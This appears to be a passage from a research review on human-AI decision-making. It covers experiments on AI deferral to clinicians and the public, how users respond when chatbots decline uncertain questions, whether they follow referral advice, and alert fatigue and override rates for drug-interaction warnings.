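Deferral undid most of the harm that the bad scores did to diagnosis, but less than half the harm to treatment. Clinicians also missed more diseases than they had without AI (46% compared with 39%), though that difference could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, a statistically significant increase.

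The overall accuracy of 64% doesn't show this shift because the changes in the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Compared with when they worked without AI, clinicians missed about 7 more diseases for every 100 that were present and wrongly diagnosed about 6 fewer for every 100 that were absent. If missing pneumonia does three times as much harm as wrongly diagnosing it, the extra missed cases add 21 units of harm, while the avoided wrong diagnoses remove only 6.

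Deferral still looks worthwhile for the system as a whole. On the 107 judgements where the AI was mostly right, its scores raised the clinicians' accuracy from 80% to about 85%. Combining these with the 28 judgements in the table gives a rough overall accuracy of 77% without AI, 79% with every score shown and 81.4% with deferral. If the clinicians had stayed at 66% on the deferred judgements, as is usually assumed, accuracy with deferral would have been 81.9%. The assumption therefore overestimated accuracy by only half a point, but it did not predict that more patients would go untreated.

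A real system would probably gain less. Jabbour and colleagues chose the 28 judgements by hand, using the correct answers, so that they could study how people respond to deferral separately from how well a machine chooses what to defer. The AI was right on only about 10% of these judgements. If a real system could identify yes-or-no predictions that were wrong 90% of the time, it could reverse them and be right 90% of the time. Real detectors are much less precise, so they hide more good predictions and let through more bad ones.

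The order of the cases is a more serious problem for the finding about missed diseases. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see either bad scores or the deferral message, so the comparison between those two groups is fairer. They missed diseases at nearly the same rate (44% and 46%), so something both groups shared may have raised the number of misses. However, a bad score can cause a miss by making a disease look unlikely, so the two groups may have reached similar rates for different reasons.

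### Why might clinicians miss more?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing AI score as a hint that the patient didn't have the disease. The knowledge check should have discouraged this, but a person can answer it correctly and still make that inference later.

They also suggest availability bias, the tendency to think something more likely if it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may settle on heart failure and give pneumonia too little thought.

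Their remaining suggestion is that deferral makes a case seem harder. On a four-point scale, clinicians rated the difficulty of these cases at 1.17 on average without AI, 1.20 with the bad scores and 1.27 with deferral. The perceived difficulty might have pushed them into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links with more diagnostic errors. This seems the weakest of the three explanations, because the difference in difficulty is small and there is no obvious reason why slower thinking would make clinicians miss more diseases without also making them diagnose more diseases that aren't there.

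The experiment can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the scores beside it. Separating them would require another group of clinicians who saw two scores and no mention of the third. If they missed just as many diseases, the two scores would be the cause, and a better-worded message wouldn't help much.

### A notice that made people more accurate

An earlier experiment did separate the notice from the prediction, but it tested members of the public, not professionals. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from camera traps in the Serengeti, which take a picture when something moves nearby. About seven in ten such photographs contain no animal, because wind or heat can also set off the camera. The researchers built an AI that sorted the photographs by itself and deferred on about 1% of them. They estimated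 that this would cut the number people had to review each month from about 109,000 to about 1,000.

They then showed 80 of the deferred photographs to 198 people and asked whether each contained an animal. They chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. Every participant saw 20 photographs with no information about the AI, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with its prediction, and 20 with both. The table shows how often people were right. The figures for photographs with a prediction are calculated from the published averages.

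| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice raised accuracy and the prediction lowered it, so people were most accurate when they saw only the notice. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated more because they learned from the notice that a photograph was difficult, but the researchers didn't record how long people spent on each photograph.

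Wrong predictions hurt accuracy more than right ones helped. Without a notice, seeing a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while seeing a right one raised it by 5.1. This happened because people and the AI struggled with the same photographs. About 70% of people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so few people were left to persuade. People were close to guessing when the AI was wrong, which made them easier to sway.

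At those rates, showing the prediction would help only if the AI were right on more than about 63% of the photographs it deferred. It was right on 58% of the full set of deferred photographs. Showing people a prediction that is slightly better than a coin toss can therefore make their decisions less accurate.

The gain from the notice is also evidence against the fixed-accuracy assumption, but it favours deferral. It doesn't directly contradict the respiratory failure results, where clinicians had three diseases to consider and saw scores for some of them. A photograph involves only one question, so no other scores can draw attention away from it when the AI defers. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the notice, but Bondi and colleagues warn that the pattern probably won't hold for every dataset, use or level of expertise.

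### Fact-checkers who saw the AI's doubts

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) does not support hiding an AI's doubtful predictions to keep them from misleading people. In its experiment, members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned money for accuracy and saw the correct answer after each statement. GPT-4o gave the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be well calibrated.

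Their method starts with a quantity they call V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it a probability x of being true. An AI that decides by itself is right with probability x if it says "true" and 1 − x if it says "false". The system should therefore decide without a person whenever

the larger of x and 1 − x > V(x)

The researchers estimated V(x), people's accuracy when the AI's probability is x, from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, its own guess would have been no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people would have done better by following it. They overruled it too often, mainly because they trusted their own research too much. For example, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. The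 best system let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and passed the rest to people.

A second experiment, with about 2,000 people, tested this system against others.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probabilities | 72.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probabilities | 74.7% |
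| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probabilities | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, so passing the uncertain statements to people was worthwhile. Showing people the AI's probabilities for those statements scored highest, but by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. With the probabilities hidden, the best cutoffs sent fewer statements to people, and human time fell from about 20 seconds per statement to 16, averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided.

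These results also give some support to the usual assumption about deferral. People who had no AI help on any statement were right on about 64% of those in the uncertain middle range. People who received only the uncertain statements, without their individual probabilities, did about as well. However, they saw the same probability on every statement, the group average of 57%, and no message that the AI was deferring.

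The experiment took place in 2024, and AI has since improved relative to people. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, the best system would pass a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### Radiologists and uncertain advice

Two of the same researchers had already run a similar experiment with professionals, in which uncertain predictions did harm. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists examine chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various abnormalities were. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' judgements with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

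The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates didn't make them more accurate on average. The estimates helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. When the AI was unsure and gave mid-range estimates, radiologists who saw them gave assessments further from the specialists' opinion and made more wrong decisions about follow-up.

A perfect reasoner could never do worse with extra information, because she could ignore it. The researchers explain the harm with a model of how radiologists combine the AI's estimate with their own. In the version that fits best,

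log-odds of the final belief = 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds of the radiologist's own belief

The AI's evidence is how far its estimate shifts the odds from the usual rate of the condition. Radiologists give this evidence a weight of 0.26, much less than they give their own reading. They also treat the AI's estimate as if it were independent of their own reading, although both are based on the same X-ray.

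Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance at 30%. The AI has picked up the same shadow and gives 40%. Because 40% is well above 10%, she treats it as new evidence that multiplies the odds by 6. Even with the low weight she gives that evidence, her estimate rises to 43%. If the AI noticed nothing beyond the shadow she had already considered, she should have stayed at 30%.

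*Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) reports a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the radiology study, blamed the lack of improvement on doctors giving the AI too little weight. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the study's model a radiologist who only underweights the AI still gains from it, though less than she could, and the harm comes from counting the same evidence twice.

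Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. In the talk, Rajpurkar proposed a slightly different split, in which the AI would read the cases it is confident about and doctors would handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. This fits the finding that the AI's estimates helped uncertain radiologists and harmed those already confident that an abnormality was absent. Rajpurkar's system would require doctors to record their own view first, which takes time, and the radiology experiment didn't test it.

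The study also didn't test deferral messages. When radiologists had no AI estimate, nothing on the screen suggested that the AI had assessed the X-ray and was uncertain. The results are a good reason to hide uncertain estimates from radiologists, but they don't show how radiologists would react to a missing estimate if they knew it had been withheld for uncertainty.

### Should people see a prediction the AI doubts?

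The four experiments seem to disagree about whether to show doubtful predictions.

| Experiment | People | Alternative to showing the prediction | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians | Deferral message | 8 points less accurate on diagnosis |
| Bondi and colleagues | Public | Deferral notice | About 3 points less accurate |
| Agarwal and colleagues, X-rays | Radiologists | No AI | Less accurate |
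| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checking | Public | Average probability for the group | No clear difference |

The experiments disagree partly because they define a doubtful prediction differently. The clinicians who saw bad scores were given predictions that were wrong nine times out of ten, so they were bound to do better without them. We can infer little from that result about a calibrated estimate of 55%. The other three experiments are closer to the choice a designer faces.

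The most likely of those three explanations is how much the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Radiologists look at the same X-ray as the AI, and participants in the Serengeti experiment looked at the same photograph. When the picture is unclear, both are likely to make the same mistake, and the AI's prediction makes the person more confident without giving them much new information. The fact-checkers could search the web, but their AI couldn't. The correlation between their judgements and the AI's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, so a doubtful prediction was less likely to repeat their own mistakes.

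How the AI presents its prediction may also matter. In the Serengeti experiment, people saw only whether the AI thought there was an animal, not how uncertain it was. A fact-checker who saw "52%" could tell that the AI's prediction was almost no help. But the radiologists also saw probabilities, and uncertain ones still misled them, so adding a percentage doesn't reliably solve the problem.

Expertise doesn't explain the pattern. Members of the public took part in both the Serengeti and fact-checking experiments, with different results, and the radiologists were specialists. But expertise may affect how large the harm is. In the study of respiratory failure, bad scores cut the diagnostic accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners from 72% to 51%, and deferral brought it back to 66%. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59%, and deferral brought it back to 63%. These groups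 were too small to test the difference properly.

The fact-checking results also come from a task in which calling a true statement false is as bad as calling a false one true, so overall accuracy is a fair measure. It isn't a fair measure in a hospital, where a policy that doesn't lower accuracy could still leave more patients untreated.

When a doctor examines the same scan or record as the AI, hiding doubtful predictions seems the better default. The screen should still list the condition and have the doctor record a judgement on it, so that the doctor doesn't overlook it because there is no score. When the person can gather evidence that the AI lacks, showing a calibrated probability probably does little harm, but the fact-checking experiment gives little reason to expect much benefit.

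A hospital could test selective advice before relying on it. Brown and colleagues propose a trial with three groups, in which clinicians see the AI's advice for every patient, for selected patients or for none. A fourth group could see the same selected advice without being told that the AI is withholding the rest, to show whether telling clinicians changes their decisions. The trial would need to count missed treatments separately from unnecessary ones and randomise the order of the cases. It would also have to run during a normal working day, because the clinicians in these experiments had time to think about each case, and a doctor handed a case mid-shift may not.

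## What do ordinary users do when a chatbot declines?

When a chatbot declines a question, no one else is assigned to answer it, unlike a case deferred to a doctor, who knows she has to decide it. The user may rephrase the question, try another chatbot, search the web, ask a professional, guess or give up, and the outcome depends on which they do.

Suppose a chatbot declines to say whether a dog can take its tablets with food. As before, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and no answer 0. The shares and accuracies in this example are invented.

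| What the owner does next | Share of owners | Chance of being right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrases until the chatbot answers | 20% | 65% | −0.4 |
| Asks another chatbot | 15% | 70% | −0.2 |
| Searches the web | 25% | 80% | 0.2 |
| Rings the vet | 20% | 95% | 0.8 |
| Guesses | 10% | 50% | −1 |
| Gives up | 10% | – | 0 |

The average is 0, which is what the simple threshold rule assumes for a decline. If the owners who guess rang the vet instead, the average would rise to 0.18. The calculation leaves out the vet's time and assumes that going without an answer does no harm. So the wording of a decline could matter a good deal if it changes where people go, but most experiments have measured how people feel about refusals instead.

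### How people rate refusals

An early study by Wester and colleagues (2024) compared ways of declining a request. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, people found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating than informative ones, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. Older models often gave these bare refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the wording of refusals, collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

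In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate replies to requests that might be innocent or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes from somebody who might want to offend people. People liked full answers best and flat refusals least. They rated refusals somewhat better when the reply gave a reason or offered a safer topic. The second-best option was "partial compliance", a reply with general information but nothing specific enough to act on. It lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

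That result doesn't carry over easily to refusals caused by doubt. Zheng and colleagues made the partial replies deliberately vague and left out any mention of refusing. A dog owner who received such a reply might not realise that her question was still unanswered.

Nahar and colleagues studied refusals caused by doubt. Each participant saw replies to 18 general questions, of which none, two or four were refusals. Some refusals gave a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Even 1.91 is low, so a reason makes people less dissatisfied with an occasional refusal but doesn't make them satisfied with it.

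All three studies collected ratings. Zheng and colleagues also asked participants how willing they would be to use the chatbot again, but nobody recorded whether they did. Nahar and colleagues' participants did not need the answers, and after a refusal they could only rate it.

### What people do next

Hardly anyone has measured what people do after a chatbot declines to answer because it is unsure. The closest evidence comes from interviews about other kinds of refusal and from the logs of a medical app.

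Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, six users and ten professionals, about refusals in mental health conversations. One user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal. Another was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help. A third came to see the refusal as a machine being careful, but still felt that nobody could help him. Six users are too few to estimate how common these reactions are.

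*Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* (Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) uses app logs from a far larger group, 62,006 adults who wanted an online consultation with a private Brazilian hospital. Each chose a complaint, such as headache, and answered fixed questions. The app then either put them in the queue for an online doctor or told them to go to an emergency department.

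People started another set of questions 66% of the time after being sent to the emergency department, compared with 9% after being offered an online doctor. Only about 9% of users went back to change an answer, so most started again, perhaps often with a different complaint. One person went through 63 sets of questions in a session.

The percentages count sets of questions rather than people, so people who tried repeatedly are counted more than once. Some users may also have had a second symptom to report. The app followed fixed rules and wasn't a chatbot, and the logs don't record who eventually went to hospital. Still, this is good evidence that many people treat an unwelcome referral as a reason to try again. A chatbot makes that even easier, because the user only has to reword the question.

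Chatbot logs could show how often users try again after a refusal. WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Figures in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) imply that about 43% of users' follow-up messages in WildChat tried the same request again, but they don't separate attempts after a refusal from attempts after a poor answer. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations but left out those in which the chatbot refused immediately. Even a full analysis of the logs would miss users who left the chatbot and went elsewhere.

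### Do people follow advice to see a professional?

When chatbots decline, they often advise the user to see a doctor or a lawyer. There is no good estimate of how often they do this across all subjects, but it is common in some. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts repeatedly turned down suggestions to seek help. On average, chatbots urged outside help again in 55.5% of their replies, but the rate varied from 2.6% for one chatbot to 99.9% for another.

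Medical disclaimers, by contrast, have almost disappeared. These tell users that an AI's output is no substitute for professional advice, and they often come with a full answer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to successive language models and found that the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. This decline may matter little in practice if users ignored the disclaimers, as participants ignored the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

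The largest study of whether people intend to follow referral advice covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free website that assesses symptoms. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) asked users what they planned to do next. The table shows the answers of those who had used the site's chatbot.

| Chatbot's advice | Users who intended to follow it |
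|---|---|
| Look after yourself at home | 85% |
| See a doctor | 28% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 31% |
| Go to an emergency room | 24% |
| Call an ambulance | 12% |

Across the last four rows, only about 27% of people the chatbot referred to a professional planned to follow its advice. Some of the others may have planned to see a different kind of professional, or to go later. Only 31% of chatbot users answered the question, the researchers work for the company that makes the tool, and nobody checked what users went on to do. *Exploring Laypersons’ Experiences With a Mobile Symptom Checker App* cites an older study in which 75% of people intended to follow an app's advice to contact their family doctor during the day. The rate probably varies a lot with the service and how easily its users can see a doctor.

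Cost and access are likely reasons people ignore advice to see a doctor. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, which found that 34% used chatbots for health. Of all adults, 22% did so partly because chatbots were cheap or free, and 15% did so to help decide whether to see a doctor. Telling this last group to see a doctor answers their question, but it doesn't help them if the chatbot tells everyone the same thing.

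KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, asked Americans who had used AI for health why they did so. Among those under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Telling these people to see a doctor doesn't solve the problem that led them to use the chatbot. Others find the advice patronising. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees said he had a computer and a telephone and already knew he could see a doctor.

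Chatbots seldom ask what is stopping people from getting help. In the conversations about suicidal thoughts, only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2%) did so.

Surveys of later visits don't show whether referrals work either, because many people may have been going anyway. According to KFF, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health saw a professional. In Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, a Gallup survey, 59% of recent users said they used AI for research before seeing a doctor, and 14% said its advice had led them to skip a visit, which is a risk of answering rather than of declining.

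All this evidence concerns health. None of these studies followed people whom a chatbot had told to see a lawyer, whose fee may be an even bigger obstacle.

### Would an answer have helped?

The harm of a decline also depends on how much an answer would have helped the user. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what level of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home.

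On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than people without an assigned chatbot.

That comparison group is a rough guide to what might happen after a chatbot declines, since they had to find help elsewhere. On this evidence, people would have lost little if the chatbots had declined to answer. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary details from users. The scenarios were also invented, and every participant had to choose a course of care, so the experiment can't show how many people would have given up.

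### Do users' ratings train models to guess?

One argument is that users penalize an assistant for declining, so companies that train on users' preferences end up with assistants that guess. The first step has good support. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment preferred false answers to refusals by a large margin, roughly 1.6 points out of 5. A model trained on those ratings would be rewarded for answering even when its answer was certain to be wrong.

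Pasch (2025) found a similar pattern in nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' replies. Refusals on ethical grounds lost much more often than ordinary replies. The gap was smaller for refusals that cited technical limits, which are closer to refusals due to doubt.

How ratings affect training is less clear. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, which score replies during training in place of human judges. The models often gave partial compliance the lowest score, although people preferred it to other refusals, and several gave flat refusals the highest score when the user's motive was harmful. Companies can evidently train a model to refuse regardless of what users think of it.

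There is also no public evidence that people leave an assistant because it declines. Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference in overall ratings between assistants that never refused, refused twice or refused four times. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the refusing assistants lower. Google has released models that leave many factual questions unanswered, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent this. When models do guess, tests that reward guessing may be as much the cause as users are.

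### Does declining build trust?

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that admitting ignorance makes people trust an assistant's other answers more. People rated the answers of an assistant that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that always answered.

However, this was a weak test. In every group, half of the answers were false, so the assistants that refused were no more reliable when they answered, and people had no reason to trust them more. The participants also spent only about 17 minutes on the study and didn't learn which answers were wrong until it was over. Trust could grow over months if an assistant's answers were better and users found out. People in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned what an AI's confidence meant when they got feedback after every trial, but nobody has run a similar experiment with refusals.

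### Declining without leaving the user stuck

In a partial decline, the assistant doesn't answer the question but tells the user what is known, what is missing and what they could do next. If a user asks whether to give their dog's tablets with food, it might reply: "Some dog tablets go with food and others need an empty stomach. I couldn't find the leaflet for this brand. You could look in the leaflet in the box for the section on giving the tablets, or ask your vet's receptionist to check."

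None of these studies tested all three parts together. Nahar and colleagues tested reasons that named what was missing without offering anything else. Zheng and colleagues tested redirections, which offered something related, and partial replies, which gave some information but hid the refusal. Each got better ratings than a bare refusal in at least some conditions. This is encouraging, but the advantage appeared only in ratings.

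The most valuable part of a refusal is probably the next step offered, because it can change where the user goes. Tang and colleagues' interviewees wanted suggestions that fitted their circumstances, such as local services. One professional proposed asking which of two crisis services the user would be more likely to contact, so that the user makes a choice instead of just receiving a number.

A partial decline can also backfire if the user treats the background information as the answer. An owner who reads that some tablets are given with food may stop there and put one in the dog's dinner. Saying first which fact is missing might reduce that risk, though this too is untested.

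## Why do people stop heeding warnings, and what prevents it?

If an assistant declines to answer, its users may turn to a worse source, which is a reason to answer with a warning instead. But people often learn to ignore warnings, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect and hospital staff call alert fatigue. Ignoring a warning may be sensible when it is nearly always wrong, even though it can look careless.

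### Most warnings about rare events are false

Suppose a hospital's software checks 1,000 drug orders, 10 of which would harm the patient. It flags 90% of the harmful orders (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the safe ones unflagged (its specificity).

| | Harmful orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No warning | 1 | 891 | 892 |

Only 9 of the 108 warnings are justified, so the positive predictive value is 8%. The software is far more reliable when it gives no warning, because 891 of the 892 orders it passes are safe, a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

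The positive predictive value is low because harmful orders are rare. In terms of odds,

odds that a warning is justified = odds that an order is harmful × (share of harmful orders flagged / share of safe orders flagged)

The odds that an order is harmful here are 1 to 99, and the software is nine times as likely to flag a harmful order as a safe one. The odds that a warning is justified are therefore 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. In a hospital with worse prescribing, a much larger share of the same software's warnings would be justified.

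| Harmful orders per 1,000 | True warnings | False warnings | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 1% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Better software helps, but it has to be very good. If 10 in 1,000 orders are harmful, the software can flag only 9 safe orders, instead of 99, for half of its warnings to be justified. That requires a specificity of about 99.1%. The software could also warn only when the evidence is stronger, but then it would miss more harmful orders.

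A warning with a low positive predictive value can still be worth heeding. If checking each flagged order takes one unit of effort, checking all 108 takes 108 units and stops nine harmful orders, so it is worthwhile if stopping one is worth more than 12 units. Preventing a fatal interaction is easily worth that much, but preventing a mild stomach upset might not be. But the doctor makes the effort every time and finds a real problem, on average, only once in 12 warnings. Even then she may never see the benefit, because the harm doesn't happen.

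### Do false alarms also make people distrust silence?

Meyer (2004) worked out how a rational user would respond to a warning system. Compliance (acting on a warning) should depend only on how often warnings are correct, and reliance (carrying on when there is no warning) only on how often the absence of a warning is correct. Wiczorek and colleagues explain that trust in warnings and trust in their absence should therefore be independent. A doctor using the drug software could be sceptical of its warnings and still relax when it gives none.

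People don't always behave this way. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the size of the damage. The table shows each aid's effect on students in a flight simulation as Cohen's d, where a negative figure means they did worse than with no aid.

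| Type of aid | Real events flagged | Non-events flagged | Effect on two measures of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 100% | 80% | −2.23 and −2.37 |
| Prone to misses | 20% | 0% | −1.01 and 0.37 |

Both aids were right 60% of the time. Only the effects of the aid prone to false alarms were statistically significant, and they were very large. But the aid prone to misses had an effect of −1.01, which is also large, so the experiment may have been too small to confirm that misses did harm.

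In that study, each aid made only one kind of mistake. Wiczorek and colleagues used blurred grids of digits to test whether the result would hold for an aid that made both. In two groups of students, the green "no threat" cue was right 90% of the time, but the red "threat" cue was right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Students who saw the less accurate red cue showed no reliance on the green one, even though it was as accurate for them as for the other group. In the other two groups, the researchers varied the green cue's accuracy instead, and this made no difference to how students responded to the red one.

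One explanation is that people fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm. Any loss of trust in the system would then make them look harder when it gives no warning. The extra looking didn't help these students, who would have done better overall by always following the cues.

Two other sets of experiments found less damage from false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a small display for aircraft that would come too close. An alert helped them spot these aircraft. In the first experiment, it made 10 false alarms and 10 misses for every 80 aircraft. In the second, with 12 new pilots, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

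The pilots who got more false alarms detected conflicts far more accurately, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. In some conditions they responded about a second later, a mild cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe suspect the delay helped, because a conflict became easier to judge as the aircraft got closer, but they couldn't fully explain why the improvement was so large.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) likewise found no sign that false alarms weakened trust in an alarm's silence. But in these experiments and those of Wickens and Colcombe, silence was more often correct whenever false alarms were more common. For example, the silence of Wickens and Colcombe's alert was correct 71% of the time in their first experiment and 82% in their second. This higher accuracy could have hidden any loss of trust caused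 by the false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues held the accuracy of silence constant, so their experiment is the better test of Meyer's rule.

Designers usually face a trade-off, because making an alarm more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe studied this trade-off, and their results favour accepting some extra false alarms. But about 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were still justified, and they warn against applying the result to systems where well below 50% are. Only 8% of the drug software's alerts were justified, which is far outside the range they tested.

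### How accurate must an aid be to help?

A poor aid can leave people worse off than having no aid, because they often keep following it when they could ignore it and use their own judgement. Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find the accuracy below which an aid starts to do harm. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

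Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the FAA using effect sizes instead of a score based on statistical significance, which depends heavily on how many people took part. They also dropped studies without a proper comparison and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their break-even point was 65%, close to the earlier one, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. The lower end mainly reflects how much the studies disagree. It makes little sense for a yes-or-no task, because people could do better than a 39% accurate aid by choosing the opposite of its advice.

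Some of that disagreement probably comes from how well people did without help. An aid that was right 67% of the time greatly improved performance in an artificial visual search, with effects of around 3, while aids that were right 80% of the time did not significantly help people flying simulated drones. Aids are most useful to people who would otherwise do badly, so one percentage is unlikely to suit every task.

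The rule is even less useful when the event is rare. "Accuracy" here means the share of all cases the system gets right, including those where it correctly gives no warning. The drug software gets 900 of every 1,000 orders right, so it easily passes a 70% test, although 11 of every 12 warnings are false. Software that never gave a warning would score 99%.

The FAA had this problem with its Conflict Probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close. Air traffic controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts. Its accuracy was above 72%, the top of Rein and colleagues' interval, when they counted a large number of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and below 39%, the bottom, when they counted none. They looked instead for a break-even point in positive predictive value, which would avoid this difficulty, but found no reliable link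 between positive predictive value and performance in the 12 studies.

### How often do doctors dismiss alerts?

The largest body of evidence on ignored warnings comes from hospital software that warns about drug interactions. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of these alerts (interval 85% to 95%). Rates were high even in hospitals that had already substantially cut the number of alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the average at 79.8%, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. The studies differ so much that neither average is a good guide to any particular hospital.

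Override rates alone don't show whether doctors are dismissing the right warnings. A perfect doctor using the invented drug software would override 99 of its 108 warnings, or 92%. A doctor who dismissed 99 warnings without reading them would have the same override rate, but would let through about eight of the nine harmful orders.

The share of overrides that were justified is therefore more useful to know, but the evidence on it is very poor. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. If doctors override 800 of 1,000 alerts, that could mean about 26 inappropriate overrides or more than 720. Reviewers may have used different standards, and the alerts may have differed. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

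How often doctors appear to override warnings also depends on how researchers count. In *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) compared studies that counted clicks on the alert's buttons with studies that searched patients' records for a later change. Three studies used both methods. If a doctor dismisses a warning about a blood thinner and then lowers the dose, that might count as an override by the first method and an acceptance by the second.

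| Study | Accepted, counting clicks | Accepted, checking records |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |

Acceptance was about twice as high on average when researchers checked the records. If that applied to the 2024 review's figure, the true override rate would be closer to 80% than 90%. But doctors don't always do what they tell the software they will do. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that "will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding an alert. An earlier study cited by Hussain and colleagues found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases.

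### Why a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue

A high override rate could come from fatigue or from careful doctors rejecting pointless alerts. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews to find out how researchers tell the difference. Only one review had a working definition of fatigue, which was the number of alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

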